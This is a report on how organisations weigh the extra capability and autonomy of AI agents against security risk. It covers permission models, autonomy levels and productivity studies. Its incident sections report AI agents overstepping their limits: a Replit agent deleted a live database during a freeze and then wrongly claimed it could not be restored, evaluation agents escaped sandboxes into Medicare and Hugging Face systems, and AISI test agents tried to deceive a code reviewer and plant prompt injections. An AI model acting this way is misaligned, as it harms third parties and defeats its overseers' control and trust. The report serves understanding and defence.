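# Capability versus trust in deploying autonomous AI agents: how organisations weigh extra tools and autonomy against security risk

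## What does an organisation grant when it deploys an agent?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by using an AI model to choose actions and software tools to perform them. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as one that reads email, runs a command or makes a payment. An agent asked to pay the month's suppliers can open the invoices, look up the orders and send the money, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it can access.

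Giving an agent more tools, wider access and longer stretches of unsupervised work generally makes it more useful, but it also increases the harm the agent can do when it errs or somebody manipulates it. In May 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and five partner agencies published joint guidance on adopting agents. The notice from CISA (2026) listed privilege escalation (an agent gaining access that nobody meant it to have), emergent behaviours and gaps in accountability among the new risks. Weighing usefulness against risk requires being clear about what a deployer hands over, because "giving the agent more autonomy" covers several separate decisions.

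### How an agent works

A company's accounts department might use an agent to process supplier invoices. When an invoice for £1,800 arrives by email, the agent reads it, finds the purchase order, compares the amounts, checks the supplier's bank details against the company's vendor record and schedules the payment. If the order number is missing, the agent has no script to follow. It might search old correspondence for the order or write to the colleague who placed it.

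Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes an agent's work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes the task or needs a person's input. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. The expense system flags a hotel charge as over the nightly cap. The agent has no record of the cap, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy from a shared drive before trying again.

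Anthropic divides an agent into four components. The model supplies the reasoning. The harness is the set of instructions and guardrails around the model, such as a rule that the invoice agent must flag any amount above £1,000. The tools in this example are the mailbox, the order database and the payment system. The environment is where the agent runs, along with the files, websites and networks it can reach. An attacker can exploit a loose harness or an overly permissive tool even when the model is good.

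### Skill, tools, permissions and autonomy

An agent's capability, meaning what it is able to do, consists of its skill and its tools. If the deployer only replaces the model with a more skilled one, the agent misreads fewer invoices, but it uses the same payment system and the same clerk confirms each payment. If the deployer instead keeps the old model and adds a tool for signing documents electronically, the agent can do a new kind of task.

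Permissions are what the surrounding systems technically let the agent do. A deployer can expand them by raising a payment limit from £500 to £5,000, without changing the model or adding tools. Autonomy is how far the agent acts without a person deciding or checking. It increases when a clerk stops confirming each payment, even if all limits stay the same.

An agent with very few tools can have a great deal of autonomy, and one with many tools can have little. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, imagine an agent whose only tool is a calculator, running continuously and unsupervised in the background of an application. An agent with a browser, a code interpreter and a dozen other tools has less autonomy than this if it keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback.

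Commercial products already make this separation. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has one setting for what the agent can touch and another for when it must ask. According to OpenAI's documentation page *Sandbox*, the first setting ranges from reading files only, through writing within the project folder, to no restrictions. The second determines when Codex issues an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse one proposed action. The "full access" option combines no restrictions with no prompts. A lower-risk preset for automated work lets Codex write inside the project folder without asking, but has it ask when it needs to go outside. Lecture slides from UT Austin apply the same two questions to every permission system: "What can it touch?" and "When must it ask?"

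### Permission and authority

A deployer can configure all of these settings as it intended and still find that the agent has done something nobody agreed to. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security chiefs published in August, gives the example of an invoice agent that notices the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse. Invoice processing depends on the service, so the agent tries to renew. The vendor may be on the approved list and the amount within the limit, but renewing means signing a contract, which has legal consequences, and nobody gave the agent the job of entering into contracts.

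Authority is what the organisation has actually sanctioned for the task. It is often narrower than the permissions, and the renewal falls in the gap. OpenAI compares how an employee, a conventional program and an agent would handle the same work:

| | Employee | Conventional software | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| An approved invoice | Reviews it and submits it | Matches it to fixed rules and processes it | Interprets the request and processes it with approved tools |
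| A subscription about to lapse | Recognises a new commitment and refers it upwards | Stops, because its rules do not cover the case | May treat renewal as part of the task and attempt payment |
| What keeps the work in bounds | An approval policy tied to the person's role | Fixed validation rules | Authority limited to the task, and an approval step outside the agent |

The employee does not handle a renewal because she knows her job does not cover it, and the conventional program cannot because its developers never wrote the code for one. Neither limit automatically applies to an agent, which has software's speed and standing access and some of the employee's latitude to improvise.

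The gap is hard to close with ordinary access controls. Payment systems check things like the payee and the amount. A spending limit can't detect whether a payment also commits the company to another year of service, because that depends on what the payment is for. The deployer could take subscription vendors off the agent's payee list or require a person to approve any new commitment, but somebody has to think of the case beforehand.

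OpenAI's example is hypothetical and does not show how often a current agent would try to renew. Many might stop and ask. Anthropic reports that it trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards the choice to pause. Employees also sometimes sign things they should not, which is why companies have signing policies. The example does show that the permissions in this set-up would not have prevented the renewal, so the company was relying on the agent's judgement, knowingly or not. OpenAI also holds that whoever deployed the agent remains responsible for the outcome. As a company that sells agents, it has an interest in assigning responsibility this way, but the distinction between permission and authority does not depend on that position.

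### Measuring reach and harm

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for comparing deployments. To apply them, suppose the invoice agent can read the whole accounts mailbox, the purchase orders and the vendor records. It can also email any address and pay any vendor on file up to £5,000 at a time without approval.

An agent's **reachable surface** is all the information and systems it can access, what it can do with them, and where it can send things. For the invoice agent, this includes every supplier's bank details, every message in the mailbox, the payment function, and any email address in the world. The last item is easy to overlook because "can send email" sounds like a single modest permission.

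**Maximum completed effect** is the worst result the agent can bring about before someone or something independent of it has to decide. Here it can exceed £5,000, because that limit applies to each payment and the set-up doesn't limit the number of payments. If the agent makes 40 payments a day and a person first looks at the account after five working days, up to £1 million could have left by then. A daily cap or an approval step for unusual payees would cut that figure sharply but leave the reachable surface about the same.

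**Effective blast radius** is the harm still possible after security controls are enforced. If the company now requires a clerk to approve every payment, the agent can no longer complete one alone, but it can still read every supplier's bank details and send them to an outside address. Two permissions that look harmless separately can together allow data to be disclosed. OpenAI makes the same point about an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies: approving the outgoing message does not undo the agent's reading of sensitive records or block other permitted ways of sending data out.

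That definition includes the word "enforced" because an instruction alone does not shrink the blast radius. A line in the harness telling the agent never to renew subscriptions may well change what the agent does, but the agent could still renew one if it misreads the line or someone persuades it to. The blast radius shrinks only when something outside the agent, such as the payment system, blocks the renewal.

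### Manipulation, and two ways to limit it

Attackers can manipulate an agent more easily than one might expect by planting instructions in material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve the candidate for interview. The system may follow the line as a command instead of treating it as part of the document. A fraudster could similarly hide a line in an invoice asking for payment to a different account. The invoice agent is vulnerable to this because most of its job is reading documents from strangers.

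Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that prompt injection can be fully prevented. Its paper *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* describes several defences, including detecting injection attempts and training models to prioritise real instructions over text that only looks like instructions. The agency argues that they all try to impose a division between instructions and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". It suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a system that outsiders can induce to use its powers for their benefit. On this view, a deployer should assume that some injections will succeed and decide how much power the model will have when one does.

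Under the principle of least privilege, which is much older than AI agents, a user or program gets only the access its task requires. The invoice agent needs access to open purchase orders but not to payroll.

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach. Harnesses are easy to confuse with sandboxes, but OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself isolate anything. Sandboxes suit coding agents well because these agents mostly edit files and run commands in one place. They offer less protection with the invoice agent, because its worst action is probably paying the wrong account through a channel the company opened on purpose.

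### Five levels of autonomy

Limits on access don't determine how much a person takes part in the work. Feng and colleagues at the University of Washington define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without user involvement. They set out five levels, each named after the user's role. The last column of the table applies these levels to the invoice agent.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | The invoice agent |
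|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work, and calls on the agent for help | The clerk processes each invoice and asks the agent to find the matching order |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution, and can take over the agent's work at any time | Clerk and agent divide the day's invoices, and the clerk takes back a disputed one |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and direction, and can pause the agent, but may have no way to take over | The agent works through the invoices and asks how to treat a supplier's new prices |
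| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | The agent pays routine invoices and asks before paying a new supplier |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log and holds an emergency off-switch | The agent pays everything, and the clerk can watch or shut it down |

The paper's main claim is that a developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy, and that the level does not simply follow from the agent's capability. To support this, Feng and colleagues vary only the autonomy, sketching how one agent would handle the same request at each of five levels. The agent can operate a computer and has tools for browsing, running code and writing documents. It is asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. At level 3 it may ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4 it picks a format and asks only for confirmation, and at level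 5 it returns with the finished report. These are hypothetical scenarios with no users or measurements, but coherent scenarios are enough for the narrow purpose of showing that one agent can run at five levels.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate each system on two five-step scales, one for technical capability and one for allowed autonomy. They describe two deployed systems that ExxonMobil runs a step below what the technology would permit. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could do this unsupervised, but a bad repair can corrupt the data systems downstream, so a person monitors it and approves consequential actions. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It only gives advice, partly because nobody can reverse a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well. Zheng and colleagues compare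 this to an employee who may be fully able to do a task but still needs a manager's approval. The account shows that a large company can decide what a system is allowed to do separately from what it is able to do. It includes no data on whether the restraint prevented any harm.

The claim that autonomy is a design decision needs some qualification. Zheng and colleagues treat capability as an upper bound on the autonomy a system may have. Feng and colleagues accept that an agent with limited capability can run autonomously on simple, well-scoped tasks, but their proposed measure of autonomy still depends partly on capability. An evaluator would first run the agent on test tasks without help, then add user involvement round by round until the agent passes, and assign the level from the help it needed. An agent that passes every task alone would count as level 5. Because a more skilled model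 needs less help, a better model would tend to score as more autonomous even if the agent's design stayed the same. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field's definitions, finds that most evaluations of agent autonomy also rely on capability benchmarks.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) concludes from usage data that autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". In Claude Code, the company's coding agent, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was smooth across model releases. Anthropic would have expected a jump at each launch if model capability alone had caused it, and suggests that users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks played a part. Working time is a rough proxy for autonomy, as Anthropic admits,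 and the figure fell somewhat after mid-January. Still, the result supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is separate from capability, but it weakens the idea that a designer sets the level once, since users also change it by how they work.

A single product can also operate at more than one level. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used products, using public documentation rather than tests. Feng also co-wrote the paper that proposed the scale, so the index is not an independent check on it. Chat assistants mostly came out at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at 4 to 5. On business platforms, the level differed between setup and use. An employee building an agent works at level 1 or 2, setting triggers and guardrails by hand, but the finished agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, started by an incoming email or a changed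 database record with no person involved. An invoice agent built this way could spend money with very little oversight, even if it got close attention during setup.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is an organisation's willingness to rely on an agent without checking its work, and an agent is trustworthy if it merits that reliance for a given task under given conditions. A clerk who has approved 300 correct payments in a row from an agent will probably start approving them without reading. Her increased trust may be justified for routine invoices, but if none of the 300 invoices was forged, she still doesn't know how the agent handles forgeries.

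Organisations can also trust agents too little and pay people to recheck work that no longer needs it. Anthropic believes this is common and argues that people still give models less latitude than they can handle. But Anthropic gains when customers delegate more, and its argument rests largely on how well agents complete tasks. For an agent that pays invoices, how well it resists malicious instructions in a document may matter more.

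An organisation can rely on enforced limits as well as on an agent's intentions, as OpenAI explains in its documentation for Codex. A company that doubts its invoice agent's judgement could reasonably let it work unsupervised if the limits cap losses at £200 a day. But limits also block some legitimate work, and OpenAI cautions that this can discourage adoption or push employees towards less governed alternatives. OpenAI gives no figures for either effect. If these effects are real, the tightest settings on one approved agent will not always give the organisation the lowest overall risk.

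## What does an organisation gain from giving agents more tools and autonomy?

Organisations accept that an agent could do more damage because they expect to get more work done. The extra work can come from a tool that makes a new task possible, from an agent that no longer waits for a person, or from several agents running at once. It is fairly easy to show each of these gains in a single case, but much harder to measure their combined effect across a company. Most of the good evidence concerns software developers.

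### New tools make new tasks possible

The gain from a tool is often all or nothing. If the invoice agent can read invoices and purchase orders but not the vendor record, it can't check bank details, so a clerk has to reopen every invoice to check them. Adding that one lookup lets the same model finish the job.

Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, connected Claude Code to its core systems, including Salesforce, Zendesk and Snowflake. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that the company gave the tool to all 550 employees and encourages them to spend about two hours a week automating repetitive work. The account has no figure for how much work this saved.

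Usage data show that agents are increasingly used for work beyond coding. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over that period. Operating software (including deploying it and monitoring systems) grew from 14% to 21%, and writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. Much of this work needs access to more than a folder of code. The models also improved during these months, so wider access may explain only part of the shift.

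### Waiting for a person

In the same data, a typical coding session has about four turns, and each user prompt sets off around 10 actions, such as reading a file or running a command. A coding task therefore takes roughly 40 actions.

Suppose that the agent needs 10 seconds for each action. When it asks for approval, its user takes a minute to notice, because she has turned to other work, and then 15 seconds to read the request and answer. These timings are invented, but they show how the delay builds up:

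| Actions in the task | No approvals | Approval for one action in ten | Approval for every action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7 minutes | 12 minutes | 57 minutes |
| 400 | 1 hour 7 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes | 9 hours 27 minutes |

Requiring approval for every action makes the task about eight and a half times longer in both rows. For the short task, that means a slow morning. The long task no longer fits into a working day, and the user spends 100 minutes reading requests. Asking about one action in ten recovers most of the lost time, so a deployer can keep some approvals and still get most of the speed.

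Vorwerck reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions under its new default, auto mode, than under its previous default. Auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a model that allows or blocks proposed actions in place of a person. The figure measures how long the agent works without interruption, not how much useful work it finishes.

Step-by-step approval matters more as agents take on longer tasks. METR, which researches and evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours".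 METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and newer models may well be beyond that limit.

The measure does not include the number of actions an agent takes. But suppose that an agent takes one action for every minute the task would take a skilled human, and that each approval again takes 15 seconds of reading. A supervisor would then spend about 54 minutes approving actions on a 214-minute task, and four hours on a 16-hour task. Either way, she would spend a quarter of the time she would have needed to do the work herself, so approving every action means she can save at most three-quarters of that time, however good the model becomes.

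Time horizons are a weaker argument for removing supervision altogether. A model working at its 50% horizon fails half the time, so someone has to check its work to find the failures. METR also reports horizons at 80% success, which are shorter and probably a better guide to which tasks an organisation can leave unsupervised.

### Several agents at once

One person can run several agents at once if each seldom needs attention. With the timings above, an agent that asks about every action works for 10 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, so one person can't keep even two busy. If each agent asks about one action in ten, it works for 100 seconds between approvals, and one person could keep seven going, not counting the time spent reading their output.

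Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, told Vorwerck that he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel and checks in when he needs to. He also leaves agents running overnight. One worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review before they join the product) ready in the morning. If it had stopped to ask for approval at 10.05 p.m. and he hadn't answered, it could have done no more work that night.

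Zhou's team picks overnight tasks with a clear measure of success, such as raising a test score for its driving software, so the agent can tell whether a change helped. The customers also supervise some work more closely. Zhou goes back to interactive mode when Claude Code reviews a colleague's pull request. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the software company Gusto, checks each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health doesn't let the agent send messages to other people without his approval. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, and their accounts don't include a count of the overnight runs that produced nothing useful. The accounts do show which work experienced users are comfortable leaving unattended.

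The gain also seems to depend on who directs the agent. Anthropic found that a prompt from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Novices reached verified success, such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or above reached it in 28–33%. However, a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so it may have rated some users as more expert because their sessions went smoothly.

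### Measured effects on developers

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling merged pull requests per person within twelve months by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

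Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many, but that increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company. To isolate the effect of AI tools, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that the tools multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 usage levels. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using the tools, then kept growing with use.

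Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two alternative methods put the average effect at about 14% and 18%, and neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They also regard their results as an upper bound for other companies, because the company they studied set no limit on AI spending and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest.

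In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) group tools by how closely a person supervises them. They combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with usage data from Microsoft. They then matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used AI. The table gives the effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a recorded set of code changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

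| Tool | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Supervised agents, which work while the developer watches | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents, which take a task and return a pull request | +34% | +72% | Not estimated |

The last row counts only the agents' own work, as a percentage of what the developer produced before. This is in addition to the gain from supervised agents, so the table does not show that supervision works better than autonomy. Among the most active developers, autonomous agents added 7% to commits, compared with 62% for supervised ones.

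Autonomous agents had a much larger effect on pull requests than on commits, which Demirer and colleagues attribute to the agents' ability to open pull requests themselves. This is some of the more direct evidence that an extra function raises output, but the count includes every pull request an agent opens, whether or not anybody wants it.

### Is it autonomy, or just AI?

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that among customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, users of auto mode, which removes most approval prompts, "ship about 25% more PRs" than other Claude Code users. Anthropic makes the claim in one sentence and doesn't say exactly whom it compared, over what period, or whether it adjusted for differences between the groups.

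Self-selection could explain the entire difference of about 25%. Before the August change, users had to turn auto mode on or have an administrator do it, and the most productive developers may have done so first. At the company that He and colleagues studied, early adopters of AI tools were already producing nearly two standard deviations more than their coworkers before they started using the tools. Demirer and colleagues checked for a similar problem by running their analysis on Docker, a tool for packaging software that contains no AI. Docker's adopters still made 23% more commits months later. Some of that may be a real benefit of Docker, and commits are not pull requests, but the result suggests that self-selection could produce a gap as large as the one for auto mode. The true effect of auto mode could be anything from nothing to more than 25%.

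A clean test of autonomy would give two randomly assigned groups the same agent and tools, but require only one group to approve each action. None of these studies did that. Demirer and colleagues come closest to separating autonomy from AI use in general, but their autonomous agents also ran in a different environment and could do different things. Products such as Codex and Claude Code can work in either mode, which makes the two even harder to distinguish.

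*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) pooled three randomised company experiments with 4,867 developers and found that access to an AI coding assistant raised completed tasks by 26%. The assistant only suggested code completions, so it had almost no autonomy. A 2025 randomised trial by Becker and colleagues involved agentic tools and found that experienced developers worked 19% slower with them, but those tools date from early 2025 and are well behind current ones. Neither experiment measured how much today's agents gain from working unsupervised.

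### Why more code does not mean as much more software

Someone still has to check the additional work. At the company with the doubling target, He and colleagues found that pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share covered by AI review tools rose from 19% to 84%.

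The company therefore kept pace partly by having agents check code as well as write it. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not increase, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But reversals miss security holes and code that works now but is hard to maintain later. The extra output was also expensive. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times.

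In the GitHub data, supervised agents increased lines of code by 741% but releases by only 20%. Eastwood's MIT Sloan article, *AI boosts worker productivity*, compares a 180% rise in coding activity with a 30% rise in releases. Only the 180% figure includes autonomous agents, because they cannot publish a release and Demirer and colleagues made no release estimate for them. The gap is still large when autonomous agents are excluded.

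Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by modelling software production as a chain of six stages: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with more effort, mostly human. The parameter θ measures how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in the previous stage's output, and σ measures how easily that output can replace effort at the current stage. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25. A σ this far below 1 means extra code is a poor substitute for the work of checking and assembling it.

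If code became unlimited while human effort stayed the same, the next stage's output would grow by a factor of (1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1)). With the fitted values this is 0.25^(−1/3), or about 1.59, so unlimited code would yield only about 59% more finished files. Repeating the calculation for the remaining four stages gives about 9% more releases. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised, and the exact percentages deserve little weight. The reasoning is more robust, since a team that can test and approve only ten changes a week won't ship more even if a hundred are waiting.

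In this model, a modest improvement near the end of the chain can increase final output more than a huge one at the start. That gives organisations a commercial reason to let agents review, merge and release code as well as write it. People currently use the review, merge and release steps to catch mistakes before they reach customers. According to Eastwood, Demirer's advice includes the more cautious option of making development teams smaller and moving people to the later stages.

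Even when software is released, people may not use it. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including the Apple and Google app stores, and found a broad increase in new apps since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them.

### From output to profit

Gains in individual productivity may also fail to raise an organisation's profit. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people carried out for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Among respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37%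 said it had added anything to their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and tax), about the same share as the year before.

A clerk who saves an hour a day on invoices does not raise profit unless the company uses that hour for something valuable or spends less on wages. The tools cost money too, and one in five respondents said operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

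The flat 37% is weak evidence that agents don't pay off. The question covered every kind of AI and asked only whether it had contributed at all, so a company whose gains had doubled would count the same in both years. Tinkoff and colleagues identify 92 "high performers", who attribute at least 5% of operating profit to AI and describe its value as significant. These respondents were more than three times as likely as others to report scaling agents in most business functions. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows around AI, compared with a quarter of the rest. However, McKinsey sells advice on that kind of redesign, and successful companies may have more money to spend on agents.

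## What has gone wrong when agents could do more?

The functions that let an agent finish a job unaided can also let it delete a database or break into another organisation's systems, and both happened in 2025 and 2026. The fullest accounts come from organisations that develop or test AI models, and there are few good accounts from ordinary businesses.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, an honest mistake, prompt injection and a misaligned model. It also describes cases from Anthropic's log of agents misbehaving inside the company.

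An overeager agent understands the user's goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. In one case from the log, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a piece of software, which engineers keep on their own computers or share with colleagues through a server. The agent deleted branches on the server, although the user may have meant only those on their own computer.

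An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect, for example because it assumes a shared resource is a test copy. Another user in the log told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a shared group of computers. The agent picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it, but that job could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic does not assign a cause to this case, though honest mistake fits best.

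The other two causes are prompt injection and a misaligned model, by which Anthropic means one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing misalignment in practice, but it wrote this before the incidents of July 2026.

The causes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic blames overeagerness for the branch deletion but also says that the agent misinterpreted the instruction, which sounds more like a mistake. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because marking each branch with its owner's name would help an agent that is confused about ownership, but not one that knows the owner and deletes the branch anyway. A server that rejects the deletion stops it in either case, and Anthropic likewise treats blocking the action as the defence in all four cases.

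### A deleted company database

Replit sells an AI agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app for members. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the live database, which SaaStr says held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

The agent could reach the live data because Replit then used a single database for both development and the finished app. Lemkin's team had assumed there were two. The agent was authorised to do much less than its access allowed. Lemkin had declared a freeze, during which it was not to change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

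Lemkin was working with the agent, so he learned of the deletion quickly. The agent wrongly told him that he could not restore the data. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it by hand, so the lasting harm was small, but a more trusting user might have given up. SaaStr calls the agent's answer deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so the answer could have been a mistake.

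Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible", and the company began separating development databases from live ones automatically. SaaStr believes this change alone would have protected its data. Giving the agent less autonomy could also have prevented the deletion, but only if the software had enforced the limits. Lemkin was supervising closely and had forbidden changes, but SaaStr says Replit's design gave him no way to enforce a freeze.

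Anthropic's log contains similar actions from everyday engineering work. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. Another tried to run migrations (changes to a database's structure) on a live database. Anthropic attributes both to overeagerness and doesn't say what harm resulted. An agent without access to the token or the live database could not have taken either action.

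No attacker planted instructions in any of these cases, so they don't show how often prompt injection succeeds against agents in business use.

### The Medicare portal

Laboratories also run agents to train them and test what they can do, sometimes without the safeguards that customers get. In June 2026 OpenAI assigned one of these internal agents to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

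The agent had no private account on the portal, and a request to research spending did not authorise it to go beyond the public pages. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or other personal information.

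Services Australia did not notice the breach. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs, but did not email the agency until 10 September, about twelve weeks after the breach. The email went to an address for public tip-offs, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites.

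### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July 2026, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company's live infrastructure and gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models, but was still checking whether the intrusion had affected partners' or customers' data.

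Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the incident had occurred during an evaluation of its own models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that these included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. The evaluation tested how well the models could handle cybersecurity problems, and OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks for it. The models were authorised only to solve the test inside an isolated environment, but they got out and entered Hugging Face's systems in search of a solution.

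Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, largely with its own AI tools. OpenAI's security team also noticed unusual activity by the models. But OpenAI had received a warning weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents moving through the network. The staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. The agents also reached systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service.

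### The UK's 122 test runs

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers a July 2026 evaluation in which agents running on seven models tried to solve a challenge inside a simulated computer network. AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools. It also switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity, to measure the models' full abilities.

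AISI ran the challenge 122 times and counted 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across 10 runs. The table breaks these actions down by model, with some of the numbers worked out by subtraction.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

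In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive the person who reviews changes into approving it, but the reviewer refused. The agents also tried to plant instructions where other people's AI systems might read and follow them, so an agent can be the source of a prompt injection as well as its target. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects outside the test.

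On 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour started, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped all the runs within an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, because AISI had no system for watching the agents as they worked. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant.

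The set-up also contributed. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the task's scope. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the open internet against other people, because it had not thought this necessary. But some agents went beyond the scope even when they had the instructions needed to solve the challenge as intended. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

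Whether these agents were misaligned depends on the definition. AISI concludes that they were trying to complete the task it had set and that the deception was a by-product. Under Anthropic's definition, which requires the agent to have a goal of its own, this looks more like an extreme form of overeagerness. In its coverage of the Australian inquiry, Information Age defines misalignment as taking actions that human users did not intend, which would also cover the deletion of the Replit database.

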